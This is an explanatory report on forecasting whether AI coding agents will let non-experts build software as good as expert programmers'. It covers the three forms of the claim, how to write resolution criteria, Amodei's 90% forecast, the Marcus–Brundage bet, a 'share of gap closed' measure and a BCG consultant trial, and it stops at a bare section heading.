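# Forecasting how much expertise AI coding tools will make unnecessary, and how to test such predictions

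## The prediction that non-experts will match expert programmers

AI coding tools write or change software from instructions in ordinary language. The first widely used ones, in 2021, completed lines that a programmer had begun to type. Current ones can turn a paragraph of description into a working program, and many people in the software industry now predict that programming skill will soon stop mattering. They say that someone who has never written code will be able to describe a program and get one as good as a professional's. In this report, a non-expert is someone without training or work experience in software development.

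People make this prediction in at least three forms, which are easy to run together and which need different evidence.

### Three different claims

In one form, the prediction is only that AI, rather than people, will type nearly all code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). This already describes some programmers' work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's tool Claude Code, wrote on X in January 2026 that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months, and put the AI-written share of code in the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). McCreary (2026), in *I don't write code anymore*, describes the same change after 25 years of programming by hand, with AI now writing the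 code and tests and reviewing the changes.

A second form of the prediction is that anyone will be able to build an app. Cherny predicted on a podcast in February 2026 that by the end of the year "everyone codes" (Fortune, 2026). Amjad Masad, who runs the online programming service Replit, says in Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers* that he has talked for more than a decade about a world with a billion developers. By October 2026, Huntley (2026) described the prediction as already true in *the craft has been commoditized, but access has not*, writing that "Everyone is now a software developer."

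The third, strong form of the prediction is that a non-expert's software will equal an expert's. Huntley comes close to this in the same essay, which also says that language models generate better code than 99% of companies could hire someone to write. The earlier *Normware* (timkellogg.me, January 2025) predicts that "normies" (accountants, lawyers and other non-engineers) will replace software engineers by making good software for their own problems.

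The first claim can be true while the third is false. The people directing the AI at Anthropic were engineers, and Amodei said in the same month as Cherny's post that some of them had stopped writing code and now focused on editing what the models produced. A figure of 100% therefore measures how much typing the tool took over, not how good Anthropic's software would be if people who had never programmed wrote the prompts. The second claim can also be true without the third. After building something with Replit in one night in January 2025, an astonished Semafor reporter concluded that almost anyone could now turn a problem into software, but still wrote that good software was not easy to build.

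The third claim is also unclear about whether non-experts will match experts who use AI tools or experts who don't. A non-expert who matches what a professional could do alone in 2020 may still be well behind a professional who now has the same tools. Forecasters avoid this ambiguity by writing a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. Even the first and simplest claim needs one. When the AI safety group Redwood Research checked Amodei's forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it had to choose whether to count code in general or only code at Anthropic. It chose code at Anthropic as the more charitable reading, and still doubted the forecast.

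### From a request to a running program

Suppose an accountant with no programming background wants a program that reads her clients' bank statements and flags duplicate payments. An early chatbot would have given her the code as text, and she would have had to save it, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Coding agents take over those steps, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026). A coding agent is an AI tool that plans, edits files, runs programs and corrects its own errors over many steps.

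An agent is a language model inside a loop. An ordinary program sends the model the accountant's request and a list of permitted actions, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command. The model's output names one of these actions. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. In the first few passes, the agent might list the files in her folder and open a statement, which shows that this bank puts the day before the month. Then it writes a script and runs it. If the script crashes on a file with a blank last line, the model receives the error message and writes a version that skips blank lines. The agent may also make up a few small statements, each with a known duplicate, and run the script on those. The loop stops when the model outputs no further action, only a message that the program is ready. Some services will also host the program if she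 wants her clients to reach it through a web page. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Masad pitches Replit by saying that users need not think about storage or servers and can worry mostly about their ideas.

Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025, means building software by prompting and judging it by how it runs, without reading the code. The accountant is vibe coding if she tries the program on last month's statements, sees three plausible duplicates and starts relying on it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition that allows "minimal review" of the code, and applies it to professionals building a quick prototype as well as to beginners.

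Professional developers mostly worked differently a year ago. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers using agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025, all with at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13 were doing familiar work and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working outside their specialty and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's choices closely. Two of them stopped it from installing extra software packages, and the third used a debugger (a program for stepping through code to find a fault) on code that misbehaved. General engineering knowledge, which the accountant also lacks, gave them some ability to supervise the agent where they lacked specific knowledge.

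Practice has shifted since then. McCreary now barely looks at code, and Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, declares human code review already dead. Masad told Platformer that some Replit engineers look at the code only when it is about to go live. Experts who no longer read code are close to vibe coding, as defined above. If they still get better results than the accountant, their advantage must come from other things they know.

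### The parts of software expertise

Writing code is one of about seven things that a software expert can do. The accountant's program needs all of them, in some amount.

The first step is deciding what to build, which starts with noticing that a program could help. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in January, most people fail here because their training never taught them to see a repeated chore as something to automate, whereas programmers see almost everything that way. The accountant has already noticed that a program could help her. Next she has to specify what it should do in enough detail to settle awkward cases, such as whether to count as duplicates the same rent paid every month, two instalments paid on one day, or a payment that the bank reversed.

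Designing means choosing how the pieces fit together, for instance whether to store the statements in a folder or a database, and whether the program could handle a second bank's file format without being rebuilt. Then a person or an AI tool writes the code. Checking means testing whether the program does what the specification requires, especially on inputs nobody has tried yet. Securing it here means preventing strangers from reading her clients' statements. Maintaining it means keeping it working when the bank changes its format next spring, and adding features without breaking the old ones.

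The accountant has domain expertise, which is command of the problem that the software is meant to solve. It makes her better than most programmers at the questions about rent and instalments, and she would also spot a false duplicate faster. She lacks coding expertise, the skill of designing, writing, checking, securing and maintaining software, and she might well put up a web page that shows the statements to anyone who guesses its address. Any comparison between experts and non-experts has to separate the two kinds of expertise. If her program beats one by a programmer who knows no accounting, the cause may be her accounting. The prediction in *Normware* depends on this distinction. The essay expresses doubt that software engineering is close to automation, but argues that engineers will become unnecessary because the people who have the problem will be able to solve it themselves.

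People disagree about how much of the expert's advantage lay in writing the code. Many respond to AI progress by saying that coding was always the easy part and deciding what to code was hard. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, argues that employers behaved as if the opposite were true. They paid programmers high salaries and put them through gruelling interviews, while the product managers who decided what to build had less rigorous interviews and earned no more than the developers. If Rašić is right, the tools have already taken over a large part of what made experts valuable. But the salary evidence is weaker than it looks, because employers were buying all seven skills in one person and the salaries don't show which of them they were paying for.

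### What coding agents can do in late 2026

The best agents now finish most well-described programming jobs without help. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the first jump to November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began to get most of his everyday coding problems right. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which pursued goals by brute force. When asked to help fix a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to trace the fault. The third came in September and October, when agents became good at 3D modelling and making games. Willison puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in the same class as Fable. He says the newest version, Fable 5.2, can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe. Anthropic reports the largest job described here,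 in a video for prospective investors that Willison (2026) transcribed in November. In it, co-founder Tom Brown says the company's model Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days with almost no human involvement, whereas earlier moves to new chips had taken dozens of engineers months. In September, *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) rated agents as very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring it.

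Most of this testimony comes from skilled programmers, and some from companies with something to sell. This can create a selection effect, a distortion caused by seeing only some cases, usually the successes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge one in their own survey. They emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and got 249 responses, a method they say favoured people who already liked AI. Blog posts can have a similar bias, because a programmer whose agent failed on a dull task has less reason to write one. None of the reports in the previous paragraph involves a non-expert using the tools.

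### The main reasons on each side

The best reason to expect the third claim to come true is that the jobs agents can finish have quickly grown longer. McCreary reports that in late 2025 AI wrote isolated snippets, which McCreary copied over by hand. In early 2026 it wrote code to satisfy tests that McCreary had written, by spring it wrote the tests too, and by October it did everything. Willison left Opus 5.5 to improve a game, and it spent 12 hours playing and rebalancing it. Brown's example ran for three days. Longer jobs contain more decisions, so an agent that works for three days without intervention has had to handle design and checking along the way. If the trend continues, the person's share will shrink towards the opening request. *We are all Product Engineers now* assumes this will happen, on the grounds that nothing structural stops agents from learning the later stages.

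The skill of specifying what a program should do may also become less necessary. In a September talk, Willison gave designing a fun game as an example of something that still needed people. Within weeks he told Opus 5.5 that his game wasn't fun enough and should be a lot more fun, and he found the result deeply entertaining. His prompt contained no technical knowledge and hardly any specification. Ball has seen models write 900 lines of code for a small circuit board that compiled without an error and ran perfectly, and wonders whether checking will matter much either.

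A forecaster might set the trend aside and check how often similar predictions have come true. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the share of them in which the predicted event happened is the base rate. People have predicted before that programmers would become unnecessary, and if few of those predictions came true, that would count against the current one. How much it counts depends on whether the earlier tools are similar enough to AI coding tools to belong in the same reference class.

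The main argument against the prediction is that specifying a program and checking it require the skill that the tool is supposed to replace. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study by Feldman and Anderson in which people without programming training produced basic programs with AI but struggled to express their intent in a prompt and to verify the output. Fawzy and colleagues' own review of 101 practitioner accounts found that many vibe coders skipped tests or asked the tool to check its own work, and that some could not repair products they had built. All of this evidence predates the models of 2026. Better models should make prompting easier, since they can work from vaguer prompts. They should help less with verification, because a person who cannot recognise a wrong answer will still miss wrong answers when they are less frequent.

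*Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* makes the point from the beginner's side. Its author thought only about features when building a first few apps, and the questions that decide whether software deserves trust do not come up in a demo. Willison, despite his enthusiasm, takes a similar view. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), recorded in mid-November, he credits his engineering skills for how fast he can operate agents, and has trouble imagining a non-specialist making software that is good for other people to use as well as for personal use. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, holds that nobody can hand their understanding over to AI, but makes exceptions for prototypes and personal software. Both sceptics would therefore have little objection to the accountant's program while only she uses it, but would object once her clients use it too.

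Much of the disagreement is about whether the person giving the instructions has to supply the missing knowledge. Willison's phrase "clearly describe" implies that they do, at least in part. But an agent could ask the accountant about rent and instalments before writing anything, and could warn her that the web page exposes her clients' statements. The agent would then be supplying the skill she lacks in specifying and securing software. Huntley suggests that the knowledge could also come from software engineers, who would build the safety controls that let everyone else release software without doing harm. The accountant's program might then be as good as a professional's, but professionals would still be needed to make it so. Ball expects most remaining bugs to come from asking for the wrong thing, and an accountant may be less likely than a programmer to do that when the program is about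 duplicate payments.

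## Turning the prediction into a question with a definite answer

Two people could watch the accountant finish her program for finding duplicate payments and disagree about whether she had matched an expert. One might point out that it caught every duplicate in last month's statements. The other might reply that a professional with the same tool would have finished in an hour and allowed for statements from a second bank. They agree about what happened, but the prediction that non-experts will match experts leaves at least seven things unspecified, and the two observers have made different assumptions about them.

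### Seven blanks

The first step is to define "non-expert". The term could describe an accountant who has never opened a coding agent, or one who has spent every evening for a year building apps with an agent. The second accountant has never taken a course but has learned a good deal about what goes wrong. If the question counts such people as non-experts, a yes may only mean that they have acquired a new kind of expertise. A limit on prior practice, say 20 hours, would exclude them.

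The tool and the budget need limits too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that rebuilding gotree, a toolkit for biologists, cost $100 to $400 in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI models rebuild existing programs. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet about AI progress, Marcus and Brundage allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. Success with a million-dollar budget would show what the technology can do, but not what the accountant could do with the few hundred dollars she can afford. The terms should also cover human help, since a programmer friend who answers three questions may supply the skill in question.

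The forecaster has to specify the kind of software in the question because many sceptics already exempt programs that only their maker uses. If the forecaster writes just "software", both sides can claim to have won.

"As capable" could refer to how well the program works, how long it took to build, how safe it is, or how easily someone can change it later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The company measures whether code works with an AI judge, which counts a coding session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026. This rule suits engineers because they notice errors. The accountant would not correct an error she could not see, so the rule might score her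 higher than an engineer for worse software.

A question with a definite answer has to specify whether the comparison expert is a new graduate, a typical professional or the best in the field. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts, uses the median programmer at a big technology company as the standard. The question also has to specify what share of non-experts must succeed. If only one accountant in fifty can do the task, it is misleading to say that "non-experts can do this", even though one of them can.

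Even the date can be ambiguous. Manifold's question writer had to decide whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, and chose the end. A forecaster also has to say whether a task must have been done by then or only be possible. Marcus and Brundage count a task if it is technically feasible, even if nobody has built a system for it.

Forecasters who leave details of a question undecided end up deciding them later, when they can see who would benefit from each choice. One Manifold question was whether a widely available AI model would be able to write a sophisticated 2,000-line program on December 31, 2025. Its creator was still adding rules that year. An amendment in April ruled out any prompt that a person had refined by going back and forth with the model, which changed the question for anyone who had bet on the assumption that users could work in the normal way.

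### Experts with the tool and experts without it

Choosing which experts to compare against also means choosing whether they get the tool, which can reverse the answer. Call people aided if they work with an AI coding tool and unaided if they don't. Suppose a judge puts each group's programs through 100 checks. In the first year, unaided experts pass 70, aided non-experts 60 and aided experts 75. Two years later, unaided experts still pass 70, but aided non-experts pass 75 and aided experts 95. Aided non-experts have overtaken unaided experts, so the prediction has come true for that comparison. It is further from coming true if the experts are aided, because their lead has grown from 15 checks to 20.

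There is some evidence that experts aided by AI are becoming more productive, so a forecaster can't treat their output as a fixed standard for comparison. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks that estimate was somewhat high too. Neither figure covers non-experts, who may have gained even more.

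Which comparison to use depends on why someone is asking. Someone who wants to know whether a small charity can now have software it could never have afforded should compare a non-expert using AI with an unaided professional of a few years ago, because the charity had to do without that professional's work. A student deciding whether to spend three years learning to program should compare a non-expert and a professional who both use AI, because the student will have the tool either way and wants to know what the training adds. An employer choosing between an accountant and an engineer who both use coding agents should make the same comparison.

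The aided comparison also depends on what people still contribute. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Aided experts should keep a lead if good planning takes coding expertise, but if it mostly takes knowledge of the problem, the accountant could plan her program as well as anyone. If the task is too easy, both groups would pass all 100 checks, and a forecaster could wrongly conclude that expertise no longer matters.

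### Did AI write 90% of code?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code, though the programmer would still have to specify the overall design. People still disagree about whether the 90 percent forecast came true, even though it is far simpler than any claim about non-experts.

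In his October 2025 assessment for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt took the forecast to be about Anthropic's own code, but he still had to decide which code to count. He counted lines that someone merges and excluded scripts that a person runs once and throws away. He included code that nobody would have written without AI, as long as it was the kind of thing employees do. From public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%, but he thought few listeners would have taken Amodei to mean that.

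Across the whole industry the forecast did much worse. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, written after the six months had passed, cites executives' statements that AI wrote over 25% of new code at Google and 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects, though both statements were months old by then. The best regular series comes from DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. It asks developers at several hundred companies how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. The answers are imprecise. For the first quarter of 2026, DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gives 27.4%, while its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives 34%. DX says in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that it reads the answers as estimates of how much work developers hand to AI,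 rather than as literal counts of code.

Nobody has counted all the code in the world, so any figure for the share written by AI is an estimate. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, traces the popular figure of 41% to an extrapolation from users of one tool, GitHub's Copilot. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a verdict on the forecast one year later, guesses that the worldwide share may well have passed 90%. But it attributes this largely to apps and services that nobody would have written before, so people could be typing as many lines as ever and still account for a shrinking share.

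| What counts as "the code" | Near the deadline | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50%, October 2025 (Redwood Research) | Over 80%, May 2026 (Anthropic) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, scripts included | Probably closer to 90% than 50%, October 2025 (Redwood Research) | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate (Anthropic) |
| Merged code at several hundred companies | 24%, last quarter of 2025 (DX) | 52%, second quarter of 2026 (DX) |
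| All code anywhere | No count | Perhaps over 90%, a guess from March 2026 (Daring Fireball) |

Amodei has defended the forecast by switching between rows of the table. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it held on many teams, but "not uniformly". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he again said the prediction had come true at Anthropic, conceded that it had not done so everywhere, and complained that people had read too much into it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on that interview, calls the prediction "still clearly wrong". *2025 in AI predictions* also marks it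 false, and rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure.

Besides judging whether Amodei's forecast came true, Greenblatt estimated how wrong it was. He took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A one-bit advantage means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, so his guess implies that he would have put the chance of a miss somewhat above 70%. He expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after it was made, between December 2025 and June 2026.

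That looks about right for Anthropic. Its figure of over 80% dates from 14 months after the forecast. The remaining lines include some that other software generated and some that Claude wrote but Anthropic's records don't attribute to it, so the share of human-typed lines may already have been below 10%. Amodei was wrong about the date but not wildly wrong about the direction, at least at his own company. The wider industry was still far from 90% in mid-2026.

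He has since made a forecast that leaves similar details unspecified. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The longer deadline falls next month, and "most or all" is open to interpretation. Anthropic's newer measure, the share of work that Claude leads, is closer to what people want to know. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported it in September. The figure covers research as well as programming, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of lines. But people can evidently still lead most of the work at a company where AI writes over 80% of the code.

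### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, proposed a criterion that does mention non-experts. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not manage a list of five tasks by 2029. One task was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The instructions could come "from natural language specification, or by interactions with a nonexpert user", and gluing together code from existing libraries did not count.

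The task appears almost unchanged in the bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins $2,000 for charity if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and pays $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome.

The bet is still open, and no judge has ruled on it. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI appeared to have solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. This is one bettor's opinion, and it predates this autumn's models.

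Even the final result may reveal little about programming. Three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI fails at those three, it can score at most seven, and Brundage loses even if AI has long since passed the programming task. The word "or" in the programming task is also a problem. An engineer could write the specification in ordinary language, covering awkward cases that a non-expert might miss, and the judges could pass the program without a non-expert having been involved.

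"Bug-free" is even harder to judge, because a bug is a difference between what a program does and what it should do, and someone has to decide what it should do. Willison describes a case from November 2026 in which the database program SQLite began returning a different result for the same query after an update. Its creator, D. Richard Hipp, ruled that the old result had been the bug, because it contradicted the documentation. The accountant's program has no documentation. If it flags the monthly rent as a duplicate, she might call that a bug, while a judge might decide that she forgot to mention a requirement.

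Even with a perfect specification, testing cannot show that a program has no bugs. If it handles 1,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that humans can't consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug. One suggested requiring only that no bug make the program essentially non-functional, and another replied that this standard was also very fuzzy.

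The Manifold question asks whether the AI's program has no more bugs than a human's version of it, instead of requiring it to be "bug-free", which the question's writer called silly and untestable. Bettors there put the chance of success by the end of 2029 at 80%. This wording seems the best fix, because it replaces an impossible standard with the comparison people care about. The test takes more work, since somebody has to build the human version. The judge also has to weigh many small bugs against one serious one, which the question's writer admits will come down to a subjective impression.

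Judges would also have trouble with "reliably" and "10,000 lines". Marcus and Brundage clarified that an AI would have to succeed on 20 papers out of 20 in their mathematics task, but the programming task has no such number. As for the line count, a wordy tool would reach 10,000 lines with a simpler program. DX found that the median change developers submit for review grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, and attributes this to the wordiness of AI.

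MirrorCode shows how close AI has come to meeting the criterion and what is still missing. According to *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, the original gotree has about 16,000 lines, and the model had to reproduce its output exactly on a large set of tests. A judge can replace "bug-free" with "gives the same output as the original on every test". But the model could run the original program to see what it did with any input, and an accountant with an idea for a new program has no finished version for the agent to run.

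### Four questions of rising difficulty

A forecaster could replace the single prediction with four questions that share most of their terms. The non-experts are adults who know the problem well and have had less than 20 hours' practice with coding agents. The experts have at least five years' professional experience. Both groups use the same publicly available tools and have the same time and money. The experts can consult someone who knows the problem, so that domain expertise doesn't decide the result, but nobody gets help from another programmer. The answer to each question is yes if, by the end of 2028, at least half of the non-experts meet the criterion. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the forecaster has to fix them before seeing any results.

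1. Can they build a personal tool that finds duplicate payments, in one day and for $50? The program succeeds if, on statements its maker has never seen, it finds at least 95 of 100 planted duplicates, raises no more than five false alarms, and finds at most two fewer than the median expert's program.
2. Can they build a booking system for an office of ten people, in a week and for $300? It succeeds if the office uses it for three months without losing a booking or giving two people the same room, and if it is out of action for no longer than the median expert's system.
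3. Can they build a public shop that takes card payments, in a month and for $2,000? It succeeds if every charge and refund in 1,000 test purchases matches an order, and if professional security testers, given five days, find no more serious flaws than in the median expert's shop.
4. Can they build a system that does the work of a small company's accounts, stock and payroll programs, and maintain it for a year through 100 requested changes, for $20,000? It succeeds if no more than four changes cause a failure, if it loses no data, and if an engineer who is new to it can add a feature at most a quarter more slowly than to the median expert's system.

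The limit of four failures matches the 4% industry benchmark that DX uses for the share of changes that fail. The last question has no minimum number of lines, so making a program needlessly long gives no advantage.

A forecaster who gives the personal tool a 95% chance and the maintained system 15% has said much more than someone who gives "non-experts will match experts" 50%. Ajeya Cotra used a similar method in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with an easy forecast and a hard one in each of five fields. Two people can also find out where they disagree. Many sceptics would probably answer yes to the duplicate-payment question and first disagree with the optimists about the office system or the shop. All four questions would probably get a yes sooner if the experts had to work without AI, and the difference between a person's forecasts with and without that restriction would show how much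 they expected experts to gain from the tools.

### Do clear criteria favour AI?

A sceptic can object that any question precise enough to settle favours AI. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can mark, by reinforcing the attempts that score well, and an agent that can run the tests can keep trying until it passes. If the hardest part of a professional's work is the part nobody has managed to write down, repeated yes answers would show only that AI does well at tasks that forecasters can specify.

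MirrorCode partly supports this objection, because the original program supplies the right answer to any input and models rebuilt most of the 25 targets perfectly. But Clark also reports that models never got a perfect score on the other eight, and never reached 99% on four of those, so a clear test evidently helps but isn't enough.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises Amodei's answer as the claim that skill acquired on checkable tasks carries over to others. The commentary mostly supports this, but predicts that models will do somewhat less well on those other tasks. It adds that many tasks that look uncheckable consist largely of parts someone can check. If that is right, results on the four questions should overstate what non-experts can do elsewhere, but not by a huge amount.

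Forecasters can also reduce the bias by hiding the judge's criterion from the person and the tool. In the question about the shop, the non-expert hears only that customers should be able to buy things, and the security testers don't reveal their list of attacks. If the agent still protects the customers' data, it has supplied a skill that its user lacks, as the prediction requires. The section on trials explains how to organise this.

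Hidden tests don't help with qualities that nobody can list in advance, such as whether a game is fun. For those, users could try an expert's version and a non-expert's without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. Their choices wouldn't measure security, though, because a user could prefer an online shop without knowing that it leaks card numbers.

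## Measuring how much expertise a tool replaces

A yes or no to the duplicate-payment question leaves out how close the non-experts came and how much the tool contributed. An accountant whose program passes 60 of 100 checks may owe most of that to the tool, or she might have passed 55 without it. To find out, a researcher needs three scores on the same task, from experts, from non-experts with the tool, and from non-experts without it. The expertise gap is the experts' lead over the unaided non-experts. The share of the gap closed is the fraction of that lead that disappears when non-experts get the tool:

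Share closed = 1 − (expert score − aided non-expert score) ÷ (expert score − unaided non-expert score)

A share of 0 means that the tool made no difference, and a share of 1 means that non-experts with the tool did as well as the experts. A share above 1 means that they did better than the experts, and a negative share means that they did worse than non-experts without the tool.

The experts in this formula work without the tool. To compare people who all have it, the researcher gives it to the experts too, but still divides by the gap that existed before anyone had it:

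Share closed, experts aided = 1 − (aided expert score − aided non-expert score) ÷ (unaided expert score − unaided non-expert score)

A value of 0 means the tool doesn't change the gap, and a negative value means it helped experts more than non-experts.

In the previous section's example, unaided experts pass 70 checks, aided non-experts pass 60 and aided experts pass 75. If unaided non-experts pass 20, the tool has closed 80% of the original 50-check gap when aided non-experts are compared with unaided experts (1 − 10/50), and 70% when they are compared with aided experts (1 − 15/50). Two years later, aided non-experts pass 75 and aided experts pass 95, so the first figure rises to 110% and the second falls to 60%.

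Both formulas become erratic when the unaided gap is small. If experts score 70 and unaided non-experts 68, a tool that adds three points to the non-experts' score closes 150% of the gap.

### The Boston Consulting Group trial

In spring 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested whether its general consultants could do data scientists' work with the help of ChatGPT. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the trial. Most of the researchers were BCG employees, and one worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The consultants used a version that ran on GPT-4 and was far weaker than current coding agents, so the results don't show what current tools can do. But the trial provides all three scores needed in the formula for unaided experts.

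BCG emailed all its consultants, and 986 signed up. The researchers split them at random into two equal groups, balanced for coding skill, degree, gender, location, role and experience of using ChatGPT for code. One group got ChatGPT and 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to prompt it for technical problems. The other group had to work without AI and was trained to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then attempted two of three tasks, chosen at random, with 90 minutes for each. Forty-four of BCG's data scientists volunteered to do the tasks without AI, and the researchers used their average as the expert score.

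In the coding task, participants wrote Python code to clean and merge two sales files and find the top five customers in a given period. In the statistics task, they had to find mistakes in an analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT might produce, interpret plots and work out probabilities. In the prediction task, they built a model from past football results and rated how predictable each match was. The designers made sure that ChatGPT would get all three tasks wrong on its own.

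Consultants scored 63 points below the data scientists on coding without ChatGPT and 14 points below with it, so the tool closed 78% of the gap. The table gives the gap without ChatGPT, then with it, followed by the share closed in brackets. Prediction scores are in hundredths. Some figures for people who had never coded are calculated from the group differences that Wiles and colleagues report.

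| Consultants | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 → 14 (78%) | 32 → 12 (63%) | 43 → 26 (40%) |
| Had never coded | 71 → 16 (77%) | 45 → 14 (69%) | 43 → 34 (21%) |
| Competent coders | 56 → 5 (91%) | 21 → 5 (76%) | 47 → 20 (57%) |

The people who had never coded are the closest match to non-experts as defined here. They gained the most points on coding and statistics, but competent coders still ended closer to the data scientists. Their gain on prediction was too small to distinguish from chance. Consultants who knew only the basics of coding closed about 65% of the gap on coding and under half on statistics, less than those who had never coded, but this difference may well be noise.

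In its summary of the trial, BCG suggests that coding builds an engineering mindset, the habit of breaking a problem into parts that one can check. It bases this on the fact that coders also did better on the statistics task, which involved no code. But competent coders did much better on statistics without ChatGPT too, so they may just have had more quantitative training.

Even the consultants who had never coded knew what a correct result should look like, because most consultants at the firm clean data with Excel or similar tools. BCG considers this knowledge critical for supervising the tool. Like the accountant, these consultants had domain expertise but lacked coding expertise.

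### What counted as a good score

The 78% also depends on how the researchers marked the coding task. Before the trial, they registered a plan to mark each answer right or wrong. But only five consultants with ChatGPT got the right five customers, and none did without it. The researchers therefore divided the task into ten steps, weighted each by its difficulty, and scored people on the steps they got right. This was sensible, because a measure on which nearly everyone scores zero can't distinguish the groups. But the new score gives credit for partly correct answers, so it doesn't show how many answers were usable. Of the 167 aided consultants who submitted something for the task, about 3% produced an answer that a client could have used.

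Scoring by steps shows where ChatGPT helped. Unaided consultants often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first messy fields. ChatGPT raised scores by 20 points on the cleaning steps and by 74 points on the later merging and filtering steps, which most unaided consultants never completed.

The prediction task had no single right answer, so the researchers scored each consultant by the distance to the nearest data scientist's answer. A consultant who built a better model than any of the data scientists would have lost points for being different. The share of the gap closed on this task therefore can't exceed 1, however good the tool becomes.

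The benchmark is imprecise because it comes from only a few dozen data scientists. On coding, the 95% confidence interval for the aided group's score relative to the data scientists' runs from about 30 points behind to about 2 points ahead, so ChatGPT may have closed anywhere from roughly 60% of the gap to all of it. Wiles and colleagues say aided consultants did "just as well as" the data scientists on this task, but the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the groups performed equally (see the section on trials).

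About half of the 986 consultants who signed up never reached the analysis. Only 573 began, and 487 finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. The aided group was also more likely to hand in the coding task. If the weakest unaided consultants gave up, those who remained would make their group look better than it was, and the trial would understate the tool's benefit. To check, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which remove the surplus finishers from the group with more of them, assuming first that they were its best performers and then its worst. The gain on coding stayed between 47 and 56 points, and the gains on the other tasks also remained. This method accounts for uneven drop-out, but it can't show whether consultants who never volunteered would have done as well.

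### Why the two groups were not interchangeable

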